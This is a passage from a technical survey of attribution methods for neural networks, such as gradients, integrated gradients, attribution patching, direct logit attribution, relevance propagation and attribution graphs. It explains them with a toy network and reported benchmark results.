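The first head helps explain why the model produced a name rather than "the", and the second helps explain why it produced "Mary" rather than "John". The second head only lowers the logit for "John", which is the kind of case Heimersheim and Nanda warn about. That effect is still part of why the model chose "Mary" rather than "John". The explanation would be misleading only if the analyst then described the second head as promoting "Mary".

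An analyst with no particular foil in mind can use the log probability of "Mary". An undated university note, *Some Reduction Theorems on "Why?" Questions*, argues that a plain "Why P?" has "rather than not P" as its default contrast, and the log probability has a similar default. If z is a token's logit and p its probability, the gradient for a target token t is

∇ log p(t) = Σ p(v) ∇[z(t) − z(v)]

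where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This is an average of the gradients of all the logit differences between the target and another token, and the likeliest alternatives count most. The single logit has no such comparison in it.

For one chosen foil f, the contrastive gradient is

∇ₓᵢ [q(t | x) − q(f | x)]

where xᵢ is the vector for the i-th token of the input x, and q is the model's score for the target or the foil. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use this formula, following a scheme that Yin and Neubig published in 2022. To get one number per input token, they take the length of the resulting vector. The subtraction has to come first. If the target's gradient is (5, 0) and the foil's is (0, 5), both have length 5 and subtracting the lengths gives 0, but the contrastive gradient is (5,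 −5), with a length of about 7.1. The token matters a great deal to the choice between the two.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested contrastive versions of several methods on Gemma-2b, a small language model they had fine-tuned to classify text. The foil was the label with the second-highest logit. They masked the 10% of input tokens that a method scored highest, and a second language model filled the gaps with text meant to fit the foil. If Gemma's label did not change, they masked another 10% at a time, up to half the text. A method did well if masking few tokens changed the label.

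On short texts labeled positive or negative, with one of the three models that filled the gaps, choosing tokens by the gradient's length required masking 33.5% of tokens on average. Choosing them by erasing one token at a time required 35.5%, and choosing them at random required 44.6%. Integrated gradients required 45.7%, and KernelSHAP, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered inputs, required 44.1%, so neither was clearly better than random choice. When Gemma sorted news articles into four topics, every method was within 2 percentage points of random choice.

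The poor results for integrated gradients and KernelSHAP may be partly due to how Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh made them contrastive. They rescaled the target's scores and the foil's scores to the same overall length before subtracting. Suppose only one word matters, and it adds 4 to the target's logit and 1 to the foil's. The word accounts for a difference of 3, but after rescaling both scores are 1, so the contrastive score is 0. Every method in the test had a foil, so the results can't show whether contrastive scores are more faithful to the model than scores for a single token.

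## What question does a gradient answer?

A gradient also has a contrast, between the component's actual value and a value right next to it. It measures how the metric would respond to that tiny change. In the clean run of the toy network y = min(a + b, 1) + c, where a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.5, the gradient is 0 for both a and b, and 1 for c.

For images, researchers plot the size of each pixel's gradient as a saliency map, in which the output is most sensitive to the brightest pixels. These maps tend to look noisy, so SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. Koenen and Wright stress that both methods measure sensitivity and do not divide the prediction into contributions. In their simulated data, one feature adds its square to the output. When that feature is −1, it raises the output by 1 compared with a value of 0, but its gradient is −2 because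 increasing the feature slightly makes its square smaller. It would therefore be wrong to read the negative gradient as "this feature lowered the output."

### When the slope is zero but the input matters

Networks often respond strongly to an input up to some point and then stop responding. Researchers call this saturation, and the cap in the toy network is an example. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents saturation as the problem with plain gradients.

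*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, gives an example from a real image-recognition network, which labels a photo "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961. As the photo brightens gradually from black, the score rises sharply at first and is nearly flat once the image reaches about 20% of its real brightness. At full brightness the gradients are therefore tiny, and the largest of them fall on irrelevant pixels below a bridge.

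In a linear model, gradient × input is the coefficient times the feature's value, and these products add up to the prediction, apart from a constant. In a saturated network they don't, and for the fireboat their sum is 0.000046. In the toy network, the products are 0 for a and b and 0.5 for c, which leaves 1 of the output's 1.5 unexplained.

### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, also uses the slopes at points before the function flattens. The analyst picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from it to the actual input x. The score of input i is

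IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that input i travels. In practice, software computes the gradient at between 20 and 300 points and averages the results.

With a baseline of zero in the toy network, a and b rise together from 0 to 1 while c rises from 0 to 0.5. The sum a + b reaches the cap halfway along the path, so the gradient for a is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, which averages 0.5. Multiplying that average by the change in a, which is 1, gives a score of 0.5, and b gets the same score. The gradient for c is always 1, but c changes by only 0.5, so it also scores 0.5. With the contrast run as the baseline, a and b change as before and keep their scores, while c doesn't change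 and scores 0.

| Method | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients from the contrast run | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The sums in the last two rows equal the differences between the clean output of 1.5 and the baseline outputs of 0 and 0.5. Integrated gradients always has this property, called completeness.

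Each of these scores roughly answers the question of how much of the change in the output would come through one input if all the inputs moved together from the baseline to their actual values. This differs from the effect of removing an input. Removing a means setting it to 0 while b stays at 1, and the path never includes that combination because a and b are equal all along it. The scores also don't trace what happened when the network ran, because it ran once, with a and b both at 1, and never processed the half-strength inputs from which a and b get their credit.

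The answer also depends on the route. If a moves first and b second, a gets the full 1 and b gets 0, and the reverse order gives the reverse result. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with a set of axioms, properties they think an attribution method should have:

- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this under saturation.
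- Sensitivity (b): a feature on which the function does not depend gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if they compute it differently.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.
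- Symmetry: two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds that scores should not change when someone rescales a feature, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and adjusts the model to match. A theorem from economics on sharing the cost of a joint project shows that only path-based methods satisfy sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, linearity and completeness together. Among single paths, only the straight line also preserves symmetry.

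This uniqueness result is weaker support than it sounds. Sarpong and Commey point out that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averages over several paths can satisfy all the axioms. One example is the Shapley value, which averages over every order of switching the features on one at a time. Take the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

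Implementation invariance also seems an odd requirement for questions about components, since components are part of the implementation. Two networks can compute the same function with different attention heads, and an analyst studying the heads wants to see that difference.

### How much of the disagreement comes from baselines

Koenen and Wright found the usual disagreement between methods on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. They explain it mainly by differences in what the methods measure, such as their baselines.

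Different baselines may explain some, but not all, of the disagreement between attribution methods. Methods with quite different procedures can agree once their baselines match. In networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, gradient × input and the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation produce identical scores. One version of DeepLIFT also produces these scores if its baseline is zero and the network has no constant terms. In practice, that version also gives results very similar to those of integrated gradients. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, however, both methods start from zero and still divide the credit differently.

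### Why a complete score can mislead

The toy network shows that a score of 0.5 for a does not mean that a small change in a would affect the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers any method that is complete and linear in a fairly weak sense, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

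Suppose a model f has one feature, with an actual value of 2 and a baseline of 0. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal f(2) − f(0), whatever the function does in between. As the feature goes from 0 to 2, model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B's rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. The feature gets a score of 1 in both models, even though raising it slightly above 2 would increase A's output and decrease B's if these trends continue.

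The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and must decide which of two behaviors the model shows near the actual input, such as "rises with this feature" or "falls with it". Sensitivity and specificity are the user's chances of being right when the model shows one behavior or the other, in each case for the model on which the user's rule does worst. For every possible rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

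which is what a user could achieve by ignoring the scores and flipping a coin. There are two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around its actual value, with at least part of the baseline outside the neighborhood in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behavior under consideration near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption easily.

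This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested two uses of the scores: predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and detecting whether the output responds to a feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On some of the five tabular datasets, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to noisy copies of the input) did much better. On the three image datasets, no method clearly beat chance. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with every feature set to its minimum, which a user could not know in advance.

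The theorem doesn't apply to every model or question. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behavior exactly. If the question is about a small enough change, the plain gradient is reliable, and is better for this purpose than methods designed to improve on it. The theorem also doesn't matter if the goal is only to divide up the difference in output from the baseline, since completeness guarantees that the attributions sum to that difference.

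Otherwise, the user can change the input and run the model again, many times if necessary. For an example with ten features and a limit on how steeply the model can respond, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where the output responds to small changes, with no false alarms. Activation patching is the equivalent for a component inside a language model.

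### Attribution patching

Patching every component this way is expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, if each neuron counts separately at every position of a 1,024-token prompt. Each patch needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all of these effects from one run on each prompt plus one backward pass to compute gradients:

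estimated effect = (contrast activation − clean activation) · gradient of the metric in the clean run

This first-order estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from one activation to the other. It is gradient × input with the contrast run as the baseline instead of zero. For the other direction, the analyst multiplies the gradient in the contrast run by the change from the contrast value to the clean value.

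| Patch in the toy network | Estimate for a | True effect of a | Estimates for a and b added up | True effect of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast values into the clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Clean values into the contrast run | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The estimate for a alone is exact in both directions. The estimate for a and b together is too small in one direction and too large in the other, because neither gradient reflects the cap that lies between the two runs.

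Edge attribution patching applies the idea to the connections between the model's components. It scores each connection by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Li and Subramani explain that when the gradient is close to zero at the clean activation, the score is small no matter how much the component matters. A common variant, EAP-IG, therefore averages gradients along the path between the two inputs.

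Small details of these methods can greatly change their results. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), single-step EAP-IG takes its gradient at the contrast input, whereas plain edge attribution patching takes it at the original input. In the toy network, this difference alone determines whether *a* has a slope of 0 or 1.

### What AtP* repaired

Kramár and colleagues looked for components with large true effects that attribution patching had missed, and found two common causes. The first is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight w becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/w), which is about 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. That rise would take the weight to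 about 0.5, but extrapolating from the slope at 0.01 gives an increase of only about 0.05, roughly a tenth of the real one.

The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a component directly raises the metric by 10 and indirectly, through later layers, lowers it by 9.5. Its total effect is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by just 5%, the estimated total is 0.025, which is twenty times too small.

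AtP*, the improved version, addresses each problem. It recomputes the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key and uses gradients only from there on. This takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. To counter cancellation, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 10, so the component no longer looks negligible.

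In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching beat the other fast methods tested, and AtP* improved on it. The attention fix accounted for most of the gain in the main example. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of the cancellation fix, since effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates as a first filter, then actually patch the highest-scoring components. This catches falsely high scores but not falsely low ones, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate an upper limit on how large a missed effect could be.

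### Newer corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch, and little of it to the patched component itself. In three model families the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the individual neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore add a second-order term:

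estimated effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here M is the metric, δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of M's second derivatives, which describe how M's slope changes. A multi-step version splits the change into smaller steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is the one about John and Mary.

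| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works very well in the first row and hardly at all in the second. In the third, it overshoots because the change in activation is so large. The correction would not help with a and b together in the toy network either, because the cap is a sharp corner and the second derivative is zero in both runs.

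Dividing the same second-order term by the first-order estimate also shows which scores to distrust. One attention head in GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching ranked it only 27th. This ratio flagged the head, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use real patches to measure the errors in attribution patching's estimates. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. So they patch a small sample of components, shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error, and use the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 real patches per layer on Gemma 2 9B, the error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to patch the components with the largest estimates.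 The improvement held on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Researchers can also learn each component's typical error from some prompts and use it to correct the component's average effect over other prompts. This cut the error by 75% to 79% on a task about recalling facts, but it increased one model's error by 52% on the name task. A few real patches are therefore still a useful check after a correction.

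Other researchers change the backward pass. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes no extra computation. GIM, from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), changes how gradients pass through attention and normalization. Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, but they scored heads one at a time, and GIM is meant to find sets of connections that work together.

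### Testing whole circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for that second purpose. It tests circuits, sets of components and connections that are supposed to account for a behavior. Everything outside the circuit gets its values from a contrast run, and the circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means that every component has its contrast value. One of the benchmark's two scores, CPR, averages f over circuits of many sizes, and higher is better. The other, CMD, averages the distance between f and 1, so it penalizes a circuit that outperforms the full model. In the first round, gradient-based attribution and methods that learn which components to keep did best at finding circuits.

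*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), one of these learning methods, was the top entry on the leaderboard by September 2026. It gives every component a score and improves the scores by training. Each step draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components unchanged, moves the others toward their contrast values, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. A single step is closely related to gradient × input and, averaged over many draws, to integrated gradients. After thousands of steps, the scores reflect how components behave in combination, which first-order estimates made separately for each component do not capture.

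Arora and colleagues' method scored 5.6 on the leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. An average above 1 means many of the circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does, partly because they leave out components that work against that answer. Such a circuit shows what can produce the answer but is a poor copy of the model. Arora and colleagues introduce a second measure because the logit difference has no upper limit.

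They also argue that the impossibility theorem does not apply to their method. Its scores only rank the components and need not add up to a particular total, and the training directly optimizes the task the user cares about, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended.

All these results depend on the contrast prompts. Mueller and colleagues note that if the contrast prompt swaps in a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids contrast prompts by computing gradients with respect to the model's weights on many paraphrases of a prompt and looking for directions the gradients share. On twelve tasks in two small models, its rankings were about as good as those from edge attribution patching, or better. But to test the rankings, the researchers had to replace the top components' activations with values from contrast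 prompts.

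## What question does splitting an output into contributions answer?

A decomposition divides an output the model actually produced among the parts that supplied it. In the clean run of the toy network y = min(a + b, 1) + c, the output is 1.5. The capped unit, min(a + b, 1), supplies 1 and c supplies 0.5. Components a and b supply nothing directly, because they affect the output only through the capped unit.

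Of the four families of method, splitting an output into contributions comes closest to answering a question about production, meaning what brought the output about through a connected process. It requires only the run that happened. Whether the output would have been lower without some part is a separate question, and the two questions can have different answers even when the output is a simple sum.

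### A logit as a sum

After the last layer, the residual stream at a given position is a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where each term is either the token's original vector or the output of one head or MLP. The final matrix holds one vector r for every token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of r and h. A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products:

logit = r · h = r · c₁ + r · c₂ + … + r · cₙ

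Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit, and researchers call the method direct logit attribution. To explain why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", the analyst replaces r with the vector for "Mary" minus the vector for "John".

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of information from earlier positions, so the analyst can split it further. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to compare how much of a logit comes from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and how much from the user's message. But by the middle layers, the vector at a position in the user's message may already contain information that earlier heads copied from the system prompt, so a contribution credited to the user's message may partly come from the system prompt.

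The one complication is that the model normalizes the stream before the final matrix. LayerNorm, the usual method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a fixed scale and shift. Only the division is a problem, because σ depends on all the components together. Analysts usually fix σ at its value from the actual run, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does. The contributions then add up to the logit, apart from a constant.

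Suppose, for simplicity, that normalization divides the stream by its length. Component p adds (3, 0), component q adds (0, 4), and the token's vector r is (1, 0). The stream is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the logit is 3/5 = 0.6.

| Component | Contribution with the length held at 5 | Logit if the component is missing | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| q | 0 | 1 | −0.4 |

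Component q adds nothing in the token's direction, but it makes the stream longer, which lowers the logit. Removing q would reduce the stream's length to 3 and raise the logit from 0.6 to 1, even though q's contribution to the logit is zero.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this gap in GPT-2 small by comparing each attention head's direct contribution with its direct effect. They computed the direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalizing again. On average the two differed by 49% of the typical direct effect. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing each σ with a constant, one layer at a time, which made its predictions only slightly worse. The gap fell to zero because the path from stream to logit was now linear. Baroni and colleagues call the 49% an error, which is fair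 if the contribution is meant to estimate the effect of removing the head. But the contributions were already an exact division of the model's logit before fine-tuning.

A layer's share can also depend on whether the total being split is a logit or a probability, and neither total is more real than the other. *IG-Lens* (2026) points out that the contributions above add up to a logit but not to a probability. Its method averages gradients through the normalization and the conversion to probabilities, so that each layer gets a share of the probability instead.

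### When later layers cancel a contribution

Direct logit attribution leaves out what later components do in response to an earlier one. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a case where this is badly misleading. In a small four-layer model, six of the eight third-layer heads consistently add roughly the negative of what one first-layer head has written, together erasing about 91% of it. When the researchers stopped those heads from receiving the first head's output, most of the erasure disappeared, so the later heads were responding to that output.

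Janiak and colleagues then chose prompts to exploit this. One ends "either on the top or on the", and the model continues with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gives the first-layer head a high score for favoring "bottom" over "top". But when they fed the head 300 unrelated texts instead, its score barely changed. The head's output happens to point toward "bottom" whatever the prompt is about. Four other high-scoring heads, one for each prompt, lost much of their score under the same test.

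The contributions still add up to the output, since the first head gets a positive contribution and the erasing heads get negative ones. But anyone who looks only at the largest positive contributions will draw the wrong conclusion. This example is also just one head in one small model, and other comparisons have found closer agreement. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked its contributions against measured direct effects for neurons in one MLP and found the same pattern, with differences only in magnitude.

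A component's direct effect doesn't guarantee a similar total effect, which also includes effects through later components. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) patched the 45 components of Chinchilla with the largest direct effects on multiple-choice answers. Total effects followed direct effects "only somewhat", and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

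Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, state the exact condition under which the summed contributions of a set of heads agree with the measured effect of removing or patching those heads. The two differ by at most ε, where ε limits how much normalization and later layers alter the result. Li et al. stress that a small ε is an extra assumption and doesn't follow from the residual stream being a sum.

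One experiment used contributions only as a first filter. It changed the numbers of two symbols in a prompt and measured the shift in Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words. Contributions narrowed the model's 384 heads to 192, and interventions did most of the narrowing by reducing these to sets of at most 12. Zeroing the chosen sets removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of the shift, while zeroing random sets matched for size and layer removed only 2% to 7%, which is good evidence that the chosen sets matter.

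### Passing the total further back

Direct contributions stop at the last step before the output, so a and b get nothing in the toy network even though the capped unit would supply nothing without them. Layer-wise relevance propagation continues backward. It starts with the output as the total "relevance" and gives each unit's relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they supplied:

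R(i) = Σⱼ [z(i→j) / Σₖ z(k→j)] × R(j)

Here R(j) is the relevance of unit j and z(i→j) is the amount that i added to j's input. The shares for each j add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

In the toy network, c receives 0.5 and the capped unit receives 1. a and b each supplied half of the capped unit's input, so they get 0.5 each. But the same cap, min(s, 1) with s = a + b, can also be built as s − ReLU(s − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. In the clean run this is 2 − 1 = 1. The rule now sends 2 back through s, giving a and b 1 each. It also sends −1 back through the ReLU, whose input is a + b − 1, giving a and b −1 each and the constant +1.

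| Part | Relevance, cap as one unit | Relevance, cap built from a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Constant inside the cap | none | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both networks compute the same function and both divisions conserve the total. They disagree about whether a and b supplied any of it.

The rule also has variants, which Koenen and Wright compare. One adds a small number to the denominator for stability. This absorbs some of the relevance, so the total is only approximately conserved. Another weights positive and negative contributions differently. If it passes back only the positive ones, an input that lowered the output gets a score of zero.

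*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) presents a method that also works backward layer by layer, and compares it directly with activation patching. On the name task in Llama 3.1 8B, the method's ranking of all 1,024 heads had a correlation of only 0.39 with the ranking by patching. The paper attributes this mainly to about 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is close to random. That explanation is plausible, but the paper acknowledges that the method also misses heads that suppress the right name.

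### Is anything conserved?

Some philosophers hold that a causal process is one that carries a conserved quantity, such as momentum. If a transformer had such a quantity, contributions would be more than a convention, because an analyst could follow the cause from one layer to the next.

The best candidate for a transferred quantity like momentum is the vector that a component adds to the residual stream. Later layers add to the stream without overwriting it, so the vector remains a term in the final sum. This follows from the network's arithmetic, whatever rule the analyst uses. If a later layer erases the vector by adding its opposite, both layers have still contributed, just as two people who push a cart equally hard from opposite sides both transfer momentum to it even though it stays still.

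The comparison fails where the network is nonlinear. In the toy network, 2 goes into the cap and 1 comes out, and nothing in the network determines which half of the 2 survived. Relevance propagation keeps the total constant there only because its rule requires it. Normalization is also a problem. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that the residual stream gets much longer from layer to layer in many models. Later layers may be making earlier information negligible by adding larger vectors. In the example with p and q, p contributes 0.6 when the stream's length is 5. If later layers stretched the stream to a length of 30, p would contribute only 0.1, even though its own vector would be unchanged.

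The sum of the contributions is a real quantity in the linear parts of a network, but mostly an accounting convention across the nonlinear parts. The most ambitious recent decompositions therefore make almost every step linear.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace an output back through several intermediate steps. Because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, they instead use features, which are learned units. Few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognizable concept such as "Texas". The procedure has six steps.

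1. Train a replacement for the MLPs. The team's version, a cross-layer transcoder, takes in the residual stream at each layer and learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones, using as few active features as possible. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used up to 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.
2. Run the model on one prompt and record what the features fail to reproduce. These differences become error terms, which the analyst adds back in.
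3. Freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the normalization scales at their values in that run. The replacement now gives exactly the model's own output on this prompt.
4. Compute the edges. The edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s times the fixed weight connecting them. If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 1.5, the edge is 3. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges.
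5. Prune the graph. The software adds up the strength of every path from each node to the output and keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.
6. Group features with similar roles by hand and label the groups.

The graph is therefore a true sum between features, and Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe its edges as exact direct effects given the frozen parts. The pruning step is cruder because it ignores the signs of the edges, so two paths that cancel each other both count as influence.

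The split is exact only for the replacement model, which approximates the original. Without error terms and freezing, the best replacement for a small 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases, which excluded easy ones. Error terms make up the difference but don't explain it. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to words in the prompt and the rest to error terms. In another graph, of Claude's response to a malware request in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

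Newer graphs may look the same, but their edges mean something different, so readers need to know how the edges were computed before comparing graphs. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a model before and after reasoning training, and its edges include indirect effects through the original model's MLPs. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers inject a concept into a model at gradually increasing strength and average the edges across those strengths, much as integrated gradients averages slopes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traces one chosen token before and after an edit to a fact the model has learned, so each node's score is a share of that token's logit. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the approach to an image generator, where even the pruned graphs had a median of several hundred nodes.

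### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known trace, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), is of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorized the pairing of Dallas with Austin, or it could first work out that the state is Texas. In the graph, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" operates alongside this one.

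Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. Pushing the "Dallas" features below zero weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and published the probabilities:

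| Next word | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | below 3.6% | 30.3% |

This is strong evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital, but weaker evidence about how much of the original "Austin" output came through that step. To get the result, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the "Texas" activations by −4 and set the "California" ones to ten times their original value. Ameisen and colleagues say changes this large are often necessary and suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. Such a large change shows what a feature can produce, which may be more than it produced at its normal strength.

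Some successful tests are also stronger evidence than others. In these experiments the researchers keep attention frozen, so a feature's direct effect on the next one uses the same fixed weights as the edge. Ameisen and colleagues therefore say that experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct edges. The real test is of the knock-on effects, where suppressing A weakens B, and the change in B then alters C and the final word. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence. In one such test they injected features for a chosen rhyme word into 25 poems just before the second line, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

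Broader tests give mixed results. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same small changes to the replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The effects differed more in size than in direction, and the discrepancies grew with each layer, so a short chain of edges is more trustworthy than a long one.

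*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a similar decline with text length, based on 36,000 interventions in conversations of two to six turns. The strongest edges almost always had the right sign, but their sizes predicted the measured effects less well as the conversations got longer.

### How much depends on the features

The same paper shows how much the explanation can depend on the choice of features. In a 14-turn conversation, a model went from refusing a user's requests to complying and finally to producing repetitive nonsense. Using features that described whole turns, the researchers traced the nonsense to features for jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to override safety training), nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers, but using features for single tokens, they traced it to "chemical compound names" and "JSON".

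A readable explanation and an accurate one may come from different sets of features. In the tests on shorter conversations, the whole-turn features, which gave the more readable explanation, had the weakest correlations with measured effects. The single-token features ranked the effects best.

Even the number of steps can depend on the type of feature used. For a prompt about capitals, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer features and 3.7 with features that each feed only one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer version has a different causal structure from the model and may hide real intermediate steps. Features can also be too narrow. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve different prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve, and features in larger sets tend to be even more specialized.

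Researchers who use these graphs reasonably present them as hypotheses to test on the original model, and Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues also argue against requiring every mechanism to be necessary for the output, because several often work in parallel and each may be worth finding. This argument supports asking about production, since a and b both fed the cap even though the output needed only one of them.

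Mueller gives another reason to trace intermediate steps. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing feeding into it. Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the target instead of the final output. This revealed earlier features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences. The original circuit lacked these earlier features, as it kept only parts with enough effect on the output.

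### What attention and absences leave out

Freezing attention leaves more unexplained. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph correctly traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier word "Sally", but this is uninformative because it doesn't show how the induction head came to attend to that word. The graph omits this step because the method takes the attention pattern as given.

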